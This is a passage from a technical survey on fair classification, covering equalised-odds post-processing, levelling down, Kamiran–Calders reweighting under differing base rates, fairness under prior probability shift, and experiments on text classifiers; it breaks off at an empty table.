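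Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs across groups. For a target TPR of 75%, the developer takes the point on each group's ROC curve where the TPR is 75%. Because the groups' FPRs can differ, each group needs only one fixed threshold if the curves are continuous. In a finite sample the scores have gaps, so an exact match may still need a little randomisation. In an example from Fairlearn's user guide, which matches TPR between men and women when predicting hospital readmission, the threshold for women is 0.110 with probability 62.8% and 0.096 otherwise. Yes-or-no predictions give only one point per group, so equal opportunity generally needs randomisation in that case.

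Hardt and colleagues applied both criteria to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. They modelled a lender that profits from a borrower only if the risk of default is below 18%, and compared its profit with the maximum possible:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
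| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The scores predicted default best for white borrowers. The lender can use that extra accuracy to turn away more white defaulters under equal opportunity, but not under equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues write that an equalised-odds classifier "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

### Levelling down

In the worked example, group A loses ten points of accuracy and group B gains nothing. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Flagging more Black patients as high risk would catch more of those cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. Once the hospital is unwilling to flag any more Black patients, the only way to close the remaining gap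 is to stop flagging some white patients, which leaves more cancers undetected and helps nobody.

They argue that this follows from maximising accuracy subject to equality. The equality constraint requires the groups' rates to match but does not set their level, and moving both groups towards the middle usually loses less accuracy than raising one all the way. The problem can therefore also occur with methods other than post-processing. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two toolkits, one of which applied reweighting to German credit data, and each time the worse-off group's figures rose while the better-off group's fell.

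Hardt and colleagues' 2016 case for equalised odds bears on this objection. They argued that the constraint makes the organisation that can improve poor predictions bear the consequences of them. A lender that maximises profit has little reason to work out which members of a small minority are creditworthy, because it loses little profit by rejecting most of them. Under equalised odds, poor predictions for that minority make the lender's predictions less accurate for all its customers. Suppose the lender in the worked example collects better data and improves group B's FPR from 0.20 to 0.15 and its TPR from 0.70 to 0.75. If 40% of each group is positive, accuracy rises from 76% to 81% in both groups, however small group B is.

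This is a good argument where the organisation suffers from its own mistakes and can reduce them. It is weaker in cancer screening, where mistakes harm patients while the hospital improves its data. It is also hard to reconcile with Hardt and colleagues' advice elsewhere in their paper to apply post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option. By then, the incentive can achieve little. Their credit data also show some levelling down, since equalised odds made it slightly harder than equal opportunity did for reliable borrowers in every group to get a loan.

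Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. In the worked example, a minimum TPR of 70% would change neither group's decisions. A minimum of 80% would change only group B's, but with yes-or-no predictions its FPR would rise from 20% to about 47%. Minimum rates protect the better-served group, but they do not reduce the false positives added by raising the other group's TPR.

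### When correcting afterwards is nearly optimal

Hardt and colleagues prove that a classifier built for fairness from the start cannot beat one corrected afterwards if the correction starts from the best possible score, R*, which is the true probability of a positive label given a person's features and group. The proof relies on R* already containing everything the features reveal about the label. Any classifier that satisfies equalised odds using all the features can be replaced by a rule that uses only R* and the group. For each person, the rule draws at random the features of someone with the same R* and group, and gives the person the decision that the classifier would make for those features. This rule has the same error rates and expected loss as the classifier.

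Real scores are estimates, so a second theorem bounds the loss from using an imperfect score R:

loss of the corrected classifier ≤ loss of the best equalised-odds classifier + 2√2 × d(R, R*).

The loss for each error lies between 0 and 1, and d is the largest difference, across all four cells and all thresholds, between the share of people whom R puts above the threshold and the share whom R* puts above it. If d is at most one percentage point, correcting afterwards adds at most 0.028 to the loss. Because d is the worst case, a score that is excellent on average but poor for the positives in a small group does not meet this condition. The theorem also does not guarantee a good classifier in absolute terms, since the best equalised-odds classifier may itself be poor.

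Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how badly post-processing can perform when the condition fails. In their main example, half of the labels are positive and the only feature is a yes-or-no one. Group membership matches the label in a share 1 − ε of cases and the feature matches it in a share 1 − 2ε, for some small ε. With ε = 5%, these shares are 95% and 90%, and the groups' base rates are 95% and 5%. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores the feature and accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Its predictions carry no information within a group, so both parallelograms shrink to the diagonal, and correction can only produce guesses that are right half of the time. A classifier that used the feature alone would satisfy equalised odds with 90% accuracy.

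A score would have avoided the problem. If the feature and the group are independent given the label, the true probabilities are:

| | Feature = 0 | Feature = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-base-rate group | 0.6% | 32% |
| High-base-rate group | 68% | 99.4% |

Using a 50% threshold for everyone reproduces the discriminatory classifier, while using 10% for the first group and 90% for the second recovers the feature exactly and so produces the fair classifier. Developers who have scores should therefore correct those rather than the yes-or-no predictions.

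Using scores does not help if the model is too restricted to learn R*. In a second example from Woodworth and colleagues, the model can use only one input. Training selects group membership, the better single predictor, and correction again yields a constant, with a squared error of 0.25. With ε = 5%, a fair model under the same restriction has a squared error of at most 0.09. Woodworth and colleagues propose training with an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then applying the random correction using the other half.

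Both examples depend on group membership predicting the label better than the available feature does, which is most likely when the training data have a very strong group–label correlation. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) looked for such failures in practice by training 11,000 models on six sets of survey data. Correcting the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried, at every level of unfairness. They suggest that modern methods for tabular data, such as gradient boosting, produce scores close to the best possible. They did not test images or text, so their results do not show whether the theorem's condition holds there.

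### The AIF360 and Fairlearn versions

The two main toolkits implement different versions of the method, which can give opposite results when positives are rare. The AIF360 version, in IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), takes yes-or-no predictions for two groups and solves the linear program in four probabilities. However, it minimises the sum of FPR′ − TPR′ over the two groups, an objective that includes neither the class ratio nor the group sizes. In the worked example, each group contributes −0.5 at B's point and 0 under any constant classifier, so the solution is B's point whatever the class ratio. This prevents the collapse, but with 5% positives the error rate is 20.5%, about four times that of predicting negative for everyone.

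The code also flips a fixed share of each batch of predictions instead of deciding separately at random for each person, and it rounds the number of flips down. This hardly matters for a batch of 1,000 people. But if a system handles one applicant at a time, 12.9% of one negative prediction rounds down to zero, so the tool would change none of group A's decisions and the error rates would stay unequal.

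Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer normally works with scores and any number of groups. For equalised odds, it goes through a grid of FPR values (1,000 by default), finds the lowest of the groups' curves at each value, and picks the best point. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the default objective is accuracy, which can lead to the all-negative solution. Developers can instead choose balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, which ranks the common points in the same order as IBM's objective.

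If a group's ROC curve lies above the chosen point, its predictions have to be made less accurate to reach that point. Fairlearn does this by ignoring the scores of randomly selected members of the group and giving them a positive prediction with a fixed probability equal to the common FPR. In the user guide's hospital example, where patients are grouped by race, Fairlearn ignores an Asian patient's score with probability 44.5% and instead predicts readmission with probability 51.1%. The probability of ignoring the score is 31.1% for Hispanic patients, 10.7% for African American patients and 7.1% for white patients. Asian patients are affected most because the underlying model predicts best for them. The guide warns about levelling down, and that in some contexts it would be unacceptable to give someone a positive prediction regardless of their features.

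By default, ThresholdOptimizer trains the classifier on the same data it uses to choose the thresholds. A flexible model makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data, so a developer may prefer to train the model first and choose the thresholds on separate data, which the tool allows.

Fairlearn enforces equalised odds exactly and has no tolerance option. Cruz and Hardt's Python package, error-parity, uses a linear program that accepts a maximum gap. In the worked example, both gaps are ten percentage points, so a tolerance of ten points requires no changes, while exact equality lowers group A's accuracy by ten points.

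### More criteria, more classes and unknown groups

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, keep the ROC construction but apply several fairness criteria at once. They find the best target rates that the groups can reach, then look for a mixture of thresholds that achieves them while changing as few decisions as possible. On data about reoffending and income, their method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be equally reliable in every group.

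With more than two classes, TPR and FPR do not describe all the errors. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) extends the linear program by giving each group a table of probabilities for changing each predicted class into each other class. Each group has two free probabilities when there are two classes, as above, but would have 28 × 27 = 756 with the 28 professions in the biography data. The developer would have to estimate the corresponding error rates from the sample.

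Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, handle many classes and also people whose group is unknown at prediction time. Their method, LinearPost, predicts the class y with the lowest value of

expected loss of y − Σ w(z, y) × P(z | x),

where x stands for the person's features, z runs over the cells, and P(z | x) is the estimated chance that the person belongs to cell z. A linear program chooses the weights w, which make a class cheaper to predict for people who probably belong to a cell that would otherwise receive it too rarely. A lender that cannot ask applicants their ethnicity could use such a rule, though it would still need a sample with recorded ethnicity to fit it. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies LinearPost to language models whose internals are closed to users. For the biography data, it enforces only equal TPRs for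 each profession, because full equalised odds would take too much computation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method, OptFair, in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. It needs no group information at prediction time and turns the adjusted values into probabilities for each class. They report that OptFair achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than LinearPost and two other post-processing methods on four data sets, three of which have four or more classes. Their guarantee resembles that of Hardt and colleagues but also requires the model that estimates group membership to be accurate, because its errors add to both the loss and the remaining unfairness.

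## When groups have different base rates

When positives are more common in one group than in the other, Kamiran–Calders reweighting removes this difference in base rates from the training data, so the classifier learns as if both groups had the same share of positives. Equalised-odds post-processing leaves the difference in place because it compares the groups only among actual positives and among actual negatives.

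### The log-odds shift

The Kamiran–Calders weight for a cell simplifies to P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | G = g), the label's share of all the data divided by its share of the group. Take everyone in group g who has the same features. Weighting multiplies the positives among them by one number and the negatives by another, so their odds of being positive change by a fixed factor, which is the overall odds divided by the group's odds. On the log scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the change is

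shift for group g = logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g).

The shift is the same for every member of the group, whatever their features. Logistic regression models the log-odds as an intercept plus one term per input. If the true log-odds have that form and group membership is an input, the shift changes only the intercept and the group coefficient. This holds exactly only in large samples and without a complexity penalty.

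Suppose group A has a base rate of 13.5% and makes up 20% of the data, while group B has a base rate of 10%. The overall share of positives is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%. Its logit is −2.12 and group A's is −1.86, so reweighting shifts group A by −0.26. Group B's logit is −2.20, so it moves by only +0.08. With the same base rates and other group sizes, the shifts are:

| Group A's share of the data | Positives overall | Shift for group A | Shift for group B |
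|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | −0.26 | +0.08 |
| 50% | 11.75% | −0.16 | +0.18 |
| 80% | 12.8% | −0.06 | +0.28 |

The two groups' shifts always differ by 0.34, the log of the odds ratio between the groups. How much each group shifts depends on its relative size, because the overall base rate is an average that lies close to the larger group's own rate. The minority therefore shifts much more than the majority.

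At a 50% threshold, these shifts have the same effect as keeping the unweighted model and giving each group its own threshold. In the first row of the table, group A's threshold would rise to 56.6% and group B's would fall to 48.1%. Post-processing often produces group-specific thresholds too, but here the base rates and group sizes determine them, not the groups' error rates.

### The cost to a small group with a high base rate

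In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these shifts in simulated data. Each data set had 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. A logistic model generated the labels from group membership and three features that had the same distribution in both groups. Group B's base rate was always 10%. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the data and had a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5%, which gave six conditions. In each of 3,000 repetitions, they trained six classifiers on every condition, with and without Kamiran–Calders weights, and used a threshold of 50%. The classifiers were logistic regression with and without a complexity penalty, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network.

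When the base rates were equal, reweighting changed neither group's FNR by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the other four conditions, it raised the FNR of the group with the higher base rate. The results for unpenalised logistic regression were:

| Size of the higher-base-rate group | Base rates, higher and lower | Its log-odds shift | Its positive-prediction rate, before and after | Rise in its FNR | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
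|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 13.5%, 10% | −0.26 | 12.6%, 11.1% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5%, 10% | −0.16 | 12.6%, 11.7% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10%, 7% | −0.18 | 8.5%, 7.5% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10%, 7% | −0.07 | 8.5%, 8.1% | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the gap between the groups' FNRs narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of the narrowing came from a rise in the minority's FNR, from 30.7% to 36.8%. The majority's FNR fell only from about 41% to 39%. The rise in the higher-base-rate group's FNR accounted for 42% of the narrowing when the groups were the same size, and for 15% when that group was the majority.

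The size of the shift only partly explains the change in FNR. The two middle rows have similar shifts, but FNR rose more in the third row, where more of the group's positives were near the threshold. Reweighting can also benefit a small group. When the minority had the lower base rate, its FNR fell by 11.2 points with reweighting, while the majority's rose by 2.0.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every condition. In the first row, reweighting removed about 154 positive predictions per 10,000 members of the minority, of which 82 were right and 72 were wrong. The unweighted model had given these people a probability between 50% and 56.6%, so removing their positive predictions, which were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, barely changed accuracy. The majority also gained about as many detected cases as the minority lost, because it was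 four times as large. A developer who checked only accuracy and the FNR gap would have seen the gap close with no apparent harm.

Reweighting also failed to achieve demographic parity. It roughly halved the gap in positive-prediction rates, for example from 4.1 points to 2.1. In the simulation, the log-odds of two people with the same features but from different groups differed by 0.7. The two shifts together remove only 0.34 of this difference, leaving 0.36 in the reweighted model. This minority therefore had some of the disadvantages of demographic parity, although the classifier still violated it.

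The same pattern appeared with all six classifiers, though only partly with the decision tree. Reweighting raised the FNR of a minority with the higher base rate by between 3.9 points (gradient boosting) and 6.2 (penalised logistic regression). With the tree, it raised the FNR of a higher-base-rate group almost as much when that group made up half of the data (4.4 points) as when it was a minority (4.5), and it did not reduce the FNR of a majority with the lower base rate. The tree's FNRs for that majority and the higher-base-rate minority were 0.3 points apart before reweighting. Afterwards the minority's FNR was 4.3 points higher, although developers often use reweighting to remove such gaps.

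Ionescu and colleagues did not run post-processing, but they suggest group-specific thresholds that equalise FNR as an alternative and leave the comparison to later work. Such thresholds would not automatically keep the minority's FNR from rising. If a developer chooses the most accurate pair of thresholds with equal FNRs, the larger group counts for more in the average, so the smaller group's FNR will tend to change more. But unlike reweighting, post-processing would also let the developer hold the minority's FNR at 30.7% and lower the majority's threshold until its FNR matched, though this would produce more false positives in the majority.

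The simulation is also simple in that the features were independent of group, so the classifiers could distinguish the groups only by the group input. When a developer leaves out race, as is now common in medicine, the shift has to act through features that correlate with race, and it will not be the same for everyone in the group.

### When the records miss cases

The simulated labels were correct, so a high recorded base rate meant a high real one. Medical records can make a group with a higher real base rate appear to have a lower one. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which women from ethnic minorities are less likely to receive screening or treatment. If the records capture only half of group A's cases, its real base rate of 13.5% appears as 6.75%. With group A still at 20% of the data and group B recorded correctly, reweighting then shifts group A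 by +0.35 instead of −0.26. The higher predictions partly correct for the missing diagnoses.

This problem occurs in real patient data. *Preparing for the bedside* used Kamiran–Calders weights based on race in a risk model for postpartum depression, and cautions that the medical centre's recorded rates probably reflected who received treatment rather than who was ill. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) instead defined the condition by scores on screening questionnaires. For its 19,430 patients, the models gave minority groups higher positive rates and lower FNRs, whereas earlier models based on medical records had rated white patients as higher risk. The choice of label can therefore determine which group appears to have the higher base rate, and so the direction of the shift.

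### Why equalised odds survives a change in base rates

Base rates can also change after a developer has finished the classifier. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses the case in which the share of positives changes by a different amount in each group, while the distribution of features within each combination of group and label stays the same. Group sizes may change too.

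Under this assumption, a fixed classifier's TPR and FPR do not change in any group. The TPR in group A is the share of the group's real positives that receive a positive prediction. The prediction depends only on a person's features and group, and the features of these real positives have the same distribution as before, so the share stays the same however many of them there are. The same argument applies to the FPR and the group's real negatives. It also covers the random changes made by post-processing, because their probabilities depend only on the original prediction and the group. Groups that had equal TPRs and FPRs before the change therefore still have them afterwards.

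Suppose a diagnostic classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, and 10% of each group is ill. The disease then becomes twice as common in group A. For every 1,000 members of that group:

| Group A | Ill | Healthy | Ill and predicted positive | Healthy and predicted positive | Positive-prediction rate | Share of positive predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
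| Before | 100 | 900 | 80 | 90 | 17% | 47% |
| After | 200 | 800 | 160 | 80 | 24% | 67% |

Group B stays as in the first row. Before the change, the classifier satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. After it, the classifier still satisfies equalised odds, but the two groups' positive-prediction rates differ by 7 points, and how often a positive prediction is right differs by about 20 points.

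For a base rate π, a group's positive-prediction rate is

FPR + π × (TPR − FPR),

so it changes in proportion to the base rate, and faster if the classifier is good at separating positives from negatives. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a change only if the changes in the two groups' base rates are in one particular ratio. With a difference of 70 points between TPR and FPR in both groups, as here, both base rates would have to rise by the same number of points. Equal proportional growth is not enough. If base rates of 10% and 20% both double, one positive-prediction rate rises by 7 points and the other by 14.

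### Thresholds after the change

When a base rate changes, a classifier that still satisfies equalised odds may no longer make the best decisions. In the example, a member of group A with a score of 50% used to have a 50% chance of being ill. Now that the disease is more common, that chance is 69%, and a member with an original score of 31% has a 50% chance. The post-processing linear program has a similar problem, because it uses the overall share of positives to find the common point with the lowest expected loss. If that share changes, the groups' error rates still match, but another common point, perhaps the constant prediction described earlier, may have a lower expected loss.

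*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image-classification tasks and found that when the frequency of disease differed between development and use, the predicted probabilities became unreliable, the chosen decision rule was no longer the best one, and some performance scores became misleading. In one example, a classifier finds 80% of malignant cases and correctly clears 90% of benign ones, whether malignant cases make up half of the images or a tenth. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions and labels agree, is 0.70 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. The paper recommends estimating the new frequency of disease, recalibrating the scores, and then resetting the decision rule and the performance measure. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting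 early cancer of the oesophagus, also identifies recalibration, the decision rule and performance assessment as the stages that need attention.

### Correcting for new base rates

If the scores are accurate probabilities and only the cell shares have changed, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction. For a group whose base rate has gone from π_old to π_new,

new log-odds = old log-odds + logit π_new − logit π_old.

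Reweighting causes the same shift, with the overall base rate in place of π_new. Kamiran–Calders weights train a classifier for an imaginary population in which every group has the overall base rate and the people within each cell are unchanged. Its probabilities would be right for that population, but in the real one they are too low for the group with the higher base rate and too high for the other.

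Reweighting can also target a nonzero correlation between group and label. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) recommends first adjusting the correlation in the training data, then training with a fairness constraint. The paper reports that this made existing constrained methods fairer and more accurate when the correlation changed. Biswas and Mukherjee's earlier method, CAPE (*Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, 2020), trains several classifiers for each group, each on a sample with a different base rate. It then estimates each group's base rate in new data and selects the classifier whose predictions best fit that rate.

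The new base rates are usually unknown, because labels arrive late or not at all. But as long as the TPR and FPR have not changed, the positive-prediction rate reveals the base rate. In the example, the classifier now flags 24% of group A, so the base rate is

(24% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 20%.

This is one of the two estimators that Asiaee and Aryan test. It becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close together, because dividing by their difference then magnifies small errors. The other estimator starts from a guess at the base rate, corrects the scores to match, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats. With known error rates and an estimated base rate, a developer can also calculate the classifier's new accuracy without new labels.

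Their full method, TAP-GPPS, estimates each group's base rate, corrects the scores and then chooses group thresholds that restore demographic parity. They tested the theory on synthetic data with two features, training with base rates of 30% and 50% and then varying them between 10% and 70%. The equalised-odds gap, here the TPR gap plus the FPR gap, stayed at about 3 points throughout, while the demographic-parity gap went from almost nothing to over 20 points. For the case in which the two groups swapped base rates, they compared several ways of setting the thresholds:

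| Method | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Thresholds for parity, uncorrected scores | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 |
| TAP-GPPS, repeated averaging | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 |
| TAP-GPPS, estimate from positive predictions | 81.1% | 2.0 | 15.4 |

Correcting the scores made hardly any difference, because the correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of everyone in a group. Their order stays the same, so accepting the top 30% of the group means accepting the same people either way. The correction matters only for choosing what share to accept. The fivefold increase in the equalised-odds gap is more important, because it means that a developer who had used post-processing to equalise error rates would undo that work by restoring demographic parity.

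On the Adult census data, Asiaee and Aryan changed the base rates by resampling people within each cell. With base rates of 15% and 40%, TAP-GPPS reduced the demographic-parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. With 20% and 25%, it reduced the gap from 14.9 points to 0.4 and lowered accuracy by half a point. With 8% and 45%, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 0.6, with an accuracy of 80.6%. Resampling within cells guarantees that the features in each cell stay the same, so these experiments confirm the algebra but do not show how often real changes in base rates take this form.

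### Stability as a definition of fairness

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) call a classifier fair if its prediction rates stay the same when the make-up of the population changes. They show that each standard fairness criterion corresponds to one kind of change.

For demographic parity, the groups' sizes change while everything within each group, including its base rate, stays the same. If a classifier gives positive predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. The most the overall rate can move is the demographic-parity gap, so it stays constant only if the groups' rates are equal. This is consistent with Asiaee and Aryan's result, because demographic parity withstands changes in group size but generally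 not unequal changes in base rates.

Equal opportunity requires the overall TPR to stay the same when the groups' shares of the real positives change but the features within each cell and the overall class ratio do not. The classifier for 100 people in the first section has a TPR of 90% in group A and 60% in group B. Group A supplies 80% of the real positives, so the overall TPR is 84%. If group A supplied only 20%, the overall TPR would be 66%, even though neither group's TPR had changed. Equalised odds also requires the overall false positive rate to stay the same when the groups' shares of the real negatives change.

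Closing the gap between groups keeps the combined rate constant but does not control its level. Taturyan and colleagues propose STABLE, a method that keeps the rate close to a chosen target across a range of group shares, so the developer need not know where the classifier will be used. STABLE trains 30 logistic regressions, each with weights that imitate a different group share, and averages their predictions with those of two constant predictors and, in most settings, some models trained on flipped labels. An optimisation program chooses how much each model contributes, keeping error low while limiting the average squared distance from the target. The averaged model does not use group membership at prediction time.

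On the Adult data and the COMPAS reoffending data, STABLE stayed closer to the target in every setting than constrained training, a post-processing method and another method designed for changing populations. Its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was better than that of constrained training and post-processing on COMPAS, but on Adult it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the aim was a small demographic-parity gap. Models were also trained on census survey data from California and tested on 11 other states. The positive-prediction rates of post-processing and constrained training fell further below the target in states with a larger share of white residents, while STABLE's stayed closer to it.

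STABLE's lead on distance from the target is partly due to the choice of measure, which disadvantages methods that weren't designed to reach that target. The post-processing method tested was also a recent randomised one that works without group membership, so the results may not apply to Hardt and colleagues' linear program.

### Changes within the cells

Equalised odds carries over only if the people within each cell stay similar, and a change in base rates often comes with a change in the kinds of cases. Suppose the diagnostic classifier in the example detects every severe case and 60% of mild ones, and half of the ill people in each group are severe cases, which gives the TPR of 80%. If the number of ill people in group A doubles from 100 to 200 and all the new cases are severe, the classifier detects 180 of the 200, or 90%. Group B's TPR is still 80%, so there is now a gap of 10 points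 even though the classifier has not changed.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains why TPR and FPR often change with the base rate in medicine. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous trait, such as blood sugar. If the average of the trait rises, more people cross the line that defines the disease. Ill people are then further above the line on average, and healthy people are closer to it, so TPR and FPR both rise. In the paper's simulation, the TPR and the share of healthy people correctly cleared each varied by 30%.

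The direction of cause and effect helps show whether the assumption holds. A disease produces symptoms, so if more people catch it, the symptoms of those who have it may well stay the same. In lending, a person's circumstances help cause default, so if defaults rise because incomes fall, the incomes of both defaulters and non-defaulters change. Likewise, in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, features and group together determine the label. Raising group A's base rate through its group coefficient would give positive labels to people with less extreme features, so the assumption would fail.

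Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption on real data in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They trained a model on 12,024 American cases to recognise skin conditions in photographs, then applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups grew from about 1 percentage point to 13. To check whether the cells themselves had changed, they weighted the two data sets to have the same mix of ages, sexes and conditions, and found that the image features still differed significantly. For instance, among women over 65 with one common type of growth, the American cases had a median of three photographs and the Colombian cases had five.

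In their second application, Schrouff and colleagues used 80% of the records of 17,641 patients in general intensive-care units to train a model to predict stays of more than three days. They then applied it to 10,442 patients in cardiac units of the same hospital. Post-processing for equalised odds across age groups reduced the gap in the general units to 0.00001 but raised it in the cardiac units from 0.05 to 0.16. The cardiac patients had different existing illnesses and treatments even after allowing for age and sex, so people with the same label and age group were no longer comparable between the two settings. Their post-processing algorithm differed from Hardt and colleagues', but any rule fitted to the error rates in the general units would face the same difficulty. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data from the intended setting early, so that developers can test for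 such changes before relying on a correction.

### Changes to the score

The result also applies only to a fixed classifier. Updating the scores can break equalised odds even when the cells have not changed. Suppose a developer corrects group A's scores for the doubled base rate but keeps the 50% threshold. That threshold now corresponds to an original score of 31%, so more members of group A receive positive predictions and both its TPR and its FPR rise, while group B's do not change. To keep the old decisions, the developer would also have to raise group A's threshold to 69%.

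Retraining also means that the developer has to recalculate the flipping probabilities or thresholds, because those chosen for the old model do not suit the new one. If the model can learn the true probabilities, training it on different cell shares adds a constant to each group's log-odds, so the order of people within each group and the group's ROC curve stay the same. Post-processing the scores can then reach the same TPRs and FPRs as before, and applying Kamiran–Calders weights first makes no difference to the final error rates. A model that is too simple to learn the true probabilities may rank people differently after reweighting. If post-processing uses yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, reweighting matters even for a model that learns the true probabilities, because it moves the single point on each group's ROC curve from which post-processing starts.

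## Experiments that vary class ratio and group–label correlation

Researchers can test directly how changes in the training set affect reweighting by building many versions of one data set and training a classifier on each. Han and colleagues did this in 2022 for text classifiers, with eight methods for reducing unfairness. Inverse-frequency weighting and the "global" version of the equal-opportunity penalty, which is applied during training, performed best as the class ratio and the group–label correlation changed. They did not test equalised-odds post-processing.

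### From the original composition to its reverse

A single number, α, controls the composition. If P(g, y) is a cell's share of the original data and Q(g, y) is its share in a balanced data set, its share of the new training set is

P′(g, y) = (1 − α) × P(g, y) + α × Q(g, y).

At α = 0 the training set keeps its original composition, and at α = 1 it is balanced. Beyond 1 the formula overshoots, so common cells become rare and rare cells become common. For the tweets described in the first section, in African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE), it gives:

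| α | Happy, AAE | Happy, SAE | Sad, AAE | Sad, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Han and colleagues use two balanced targets. Joint balance gives every group–label cell the same share, while conditional balance evens out the groups within each label but keeps the class ratio. The two are identical for the tweets because the class ratio is already even. In a set of biographies where 90% of nurses are women, conditional balance lowers that share to 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2. When the formula produces a negative share, Han and colleagues set it to zero and rescale the others.

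They build each training set by drawing examples at random, with replacement, from the original cells. The mix of examples within a cell therefore stays the same on average, and only the cells' shares of the training set change. The test set never changes.

### The TPR gap and the distance to the optimum

To measure unfairness, Han and colleagues treat each label in turn as the positive one, find the difference between the groups' TPRs, and combine the differences as a root mean square:

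gap = √( (1/C) × Σ gap_y² ),

where C is the number of labels. They describe this as a measure of equal opportunity. With two labels, however, the TPR gap for "sad" is the same size as the FPR gap for "happy", so a score of zero requires equalised odds. Squaring also stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, as they can in the average odds difference.

With many labels, the measure weights each one equally, so a TPR gap among rappers (0.4% of the biographies) counts as much as one among professors (30%). Accuracy, by contrast, depends mostly on the common professions.

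Several of the methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so Han and colleagues needed a rule for choosing it. They used the distance to the optimum, which is the straight-line distance from a classifier's results to 100% accuracy and a gap of zero:

distance = √( (100 − accuracy)² + gap² ).

A lower distance is better. A classifier with 75% accuracy and a 10-point gap has a distance of 26.9. Raising its accuracy by one point would reduce the distance by about 0.9, while narrowing the gap by one point would reduce it by about 0.4. Once gaps are small, the rule therefore gives more credit for a gain in accuracy than for an equal reduction in the gap.

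Han and colleagues tried 40 settings for each training penalty and 60 for basic adversarial training. Inverse-frequency weighting has nothing to tune, so its good results did not come from a long search. For the tweets, they chose the settings on a validation set with equal numbers in all four cells. A developer whose only data are skewed would have to discard examples to build such a set.

### Four experiments on tweets

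DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets, converted each tweet into a list of numbers, known as a representation. Han and colleagues left DeepMoji unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output. With the original composition and 100,000 training tweets, the average results of five runs were:

| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 72.5% | 39.2 | 47.9 |
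| Inverse-frequency weights | Gives every cell the same total weight | 76.0% | 13.8 | 27.7 |
| Downsampling | Discards tweets until the groups are equal within each label | 75.9% | 13.1 | 27.4 |
| Adversarial training | Penalises representations that reveal the group | 75.1% | 9.6 | 26.7 |
| Diverse adversarial training | Does the same with several group detectors | 75.7% | 10.1 | 26.3 |
| FairBatch | Changes how often it samples each cell during training | 75.0% | 9.5 | 26.8 |
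| Penalty, within labels | Pushes the groups' losses together within each label | 75.1% | 9.3 | 26.6 |
| Penalty, global | Pushes all cells' losses towards the overall average | 75.6% | 10.2 | 26.4 |
| Null-space projection | Removes group information from finished representations | 73.2% | 18.0 | 32.3 |

All eight methods raised accuracy as well as fairness, because the correlation in the training tweets is absent from the test tweets, and a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes. Inverse-frequency weighting did not win here. Its gap was about four points wider than those of the methods that act during training. Its advantage appeared when the composition changed:

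| What varied | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
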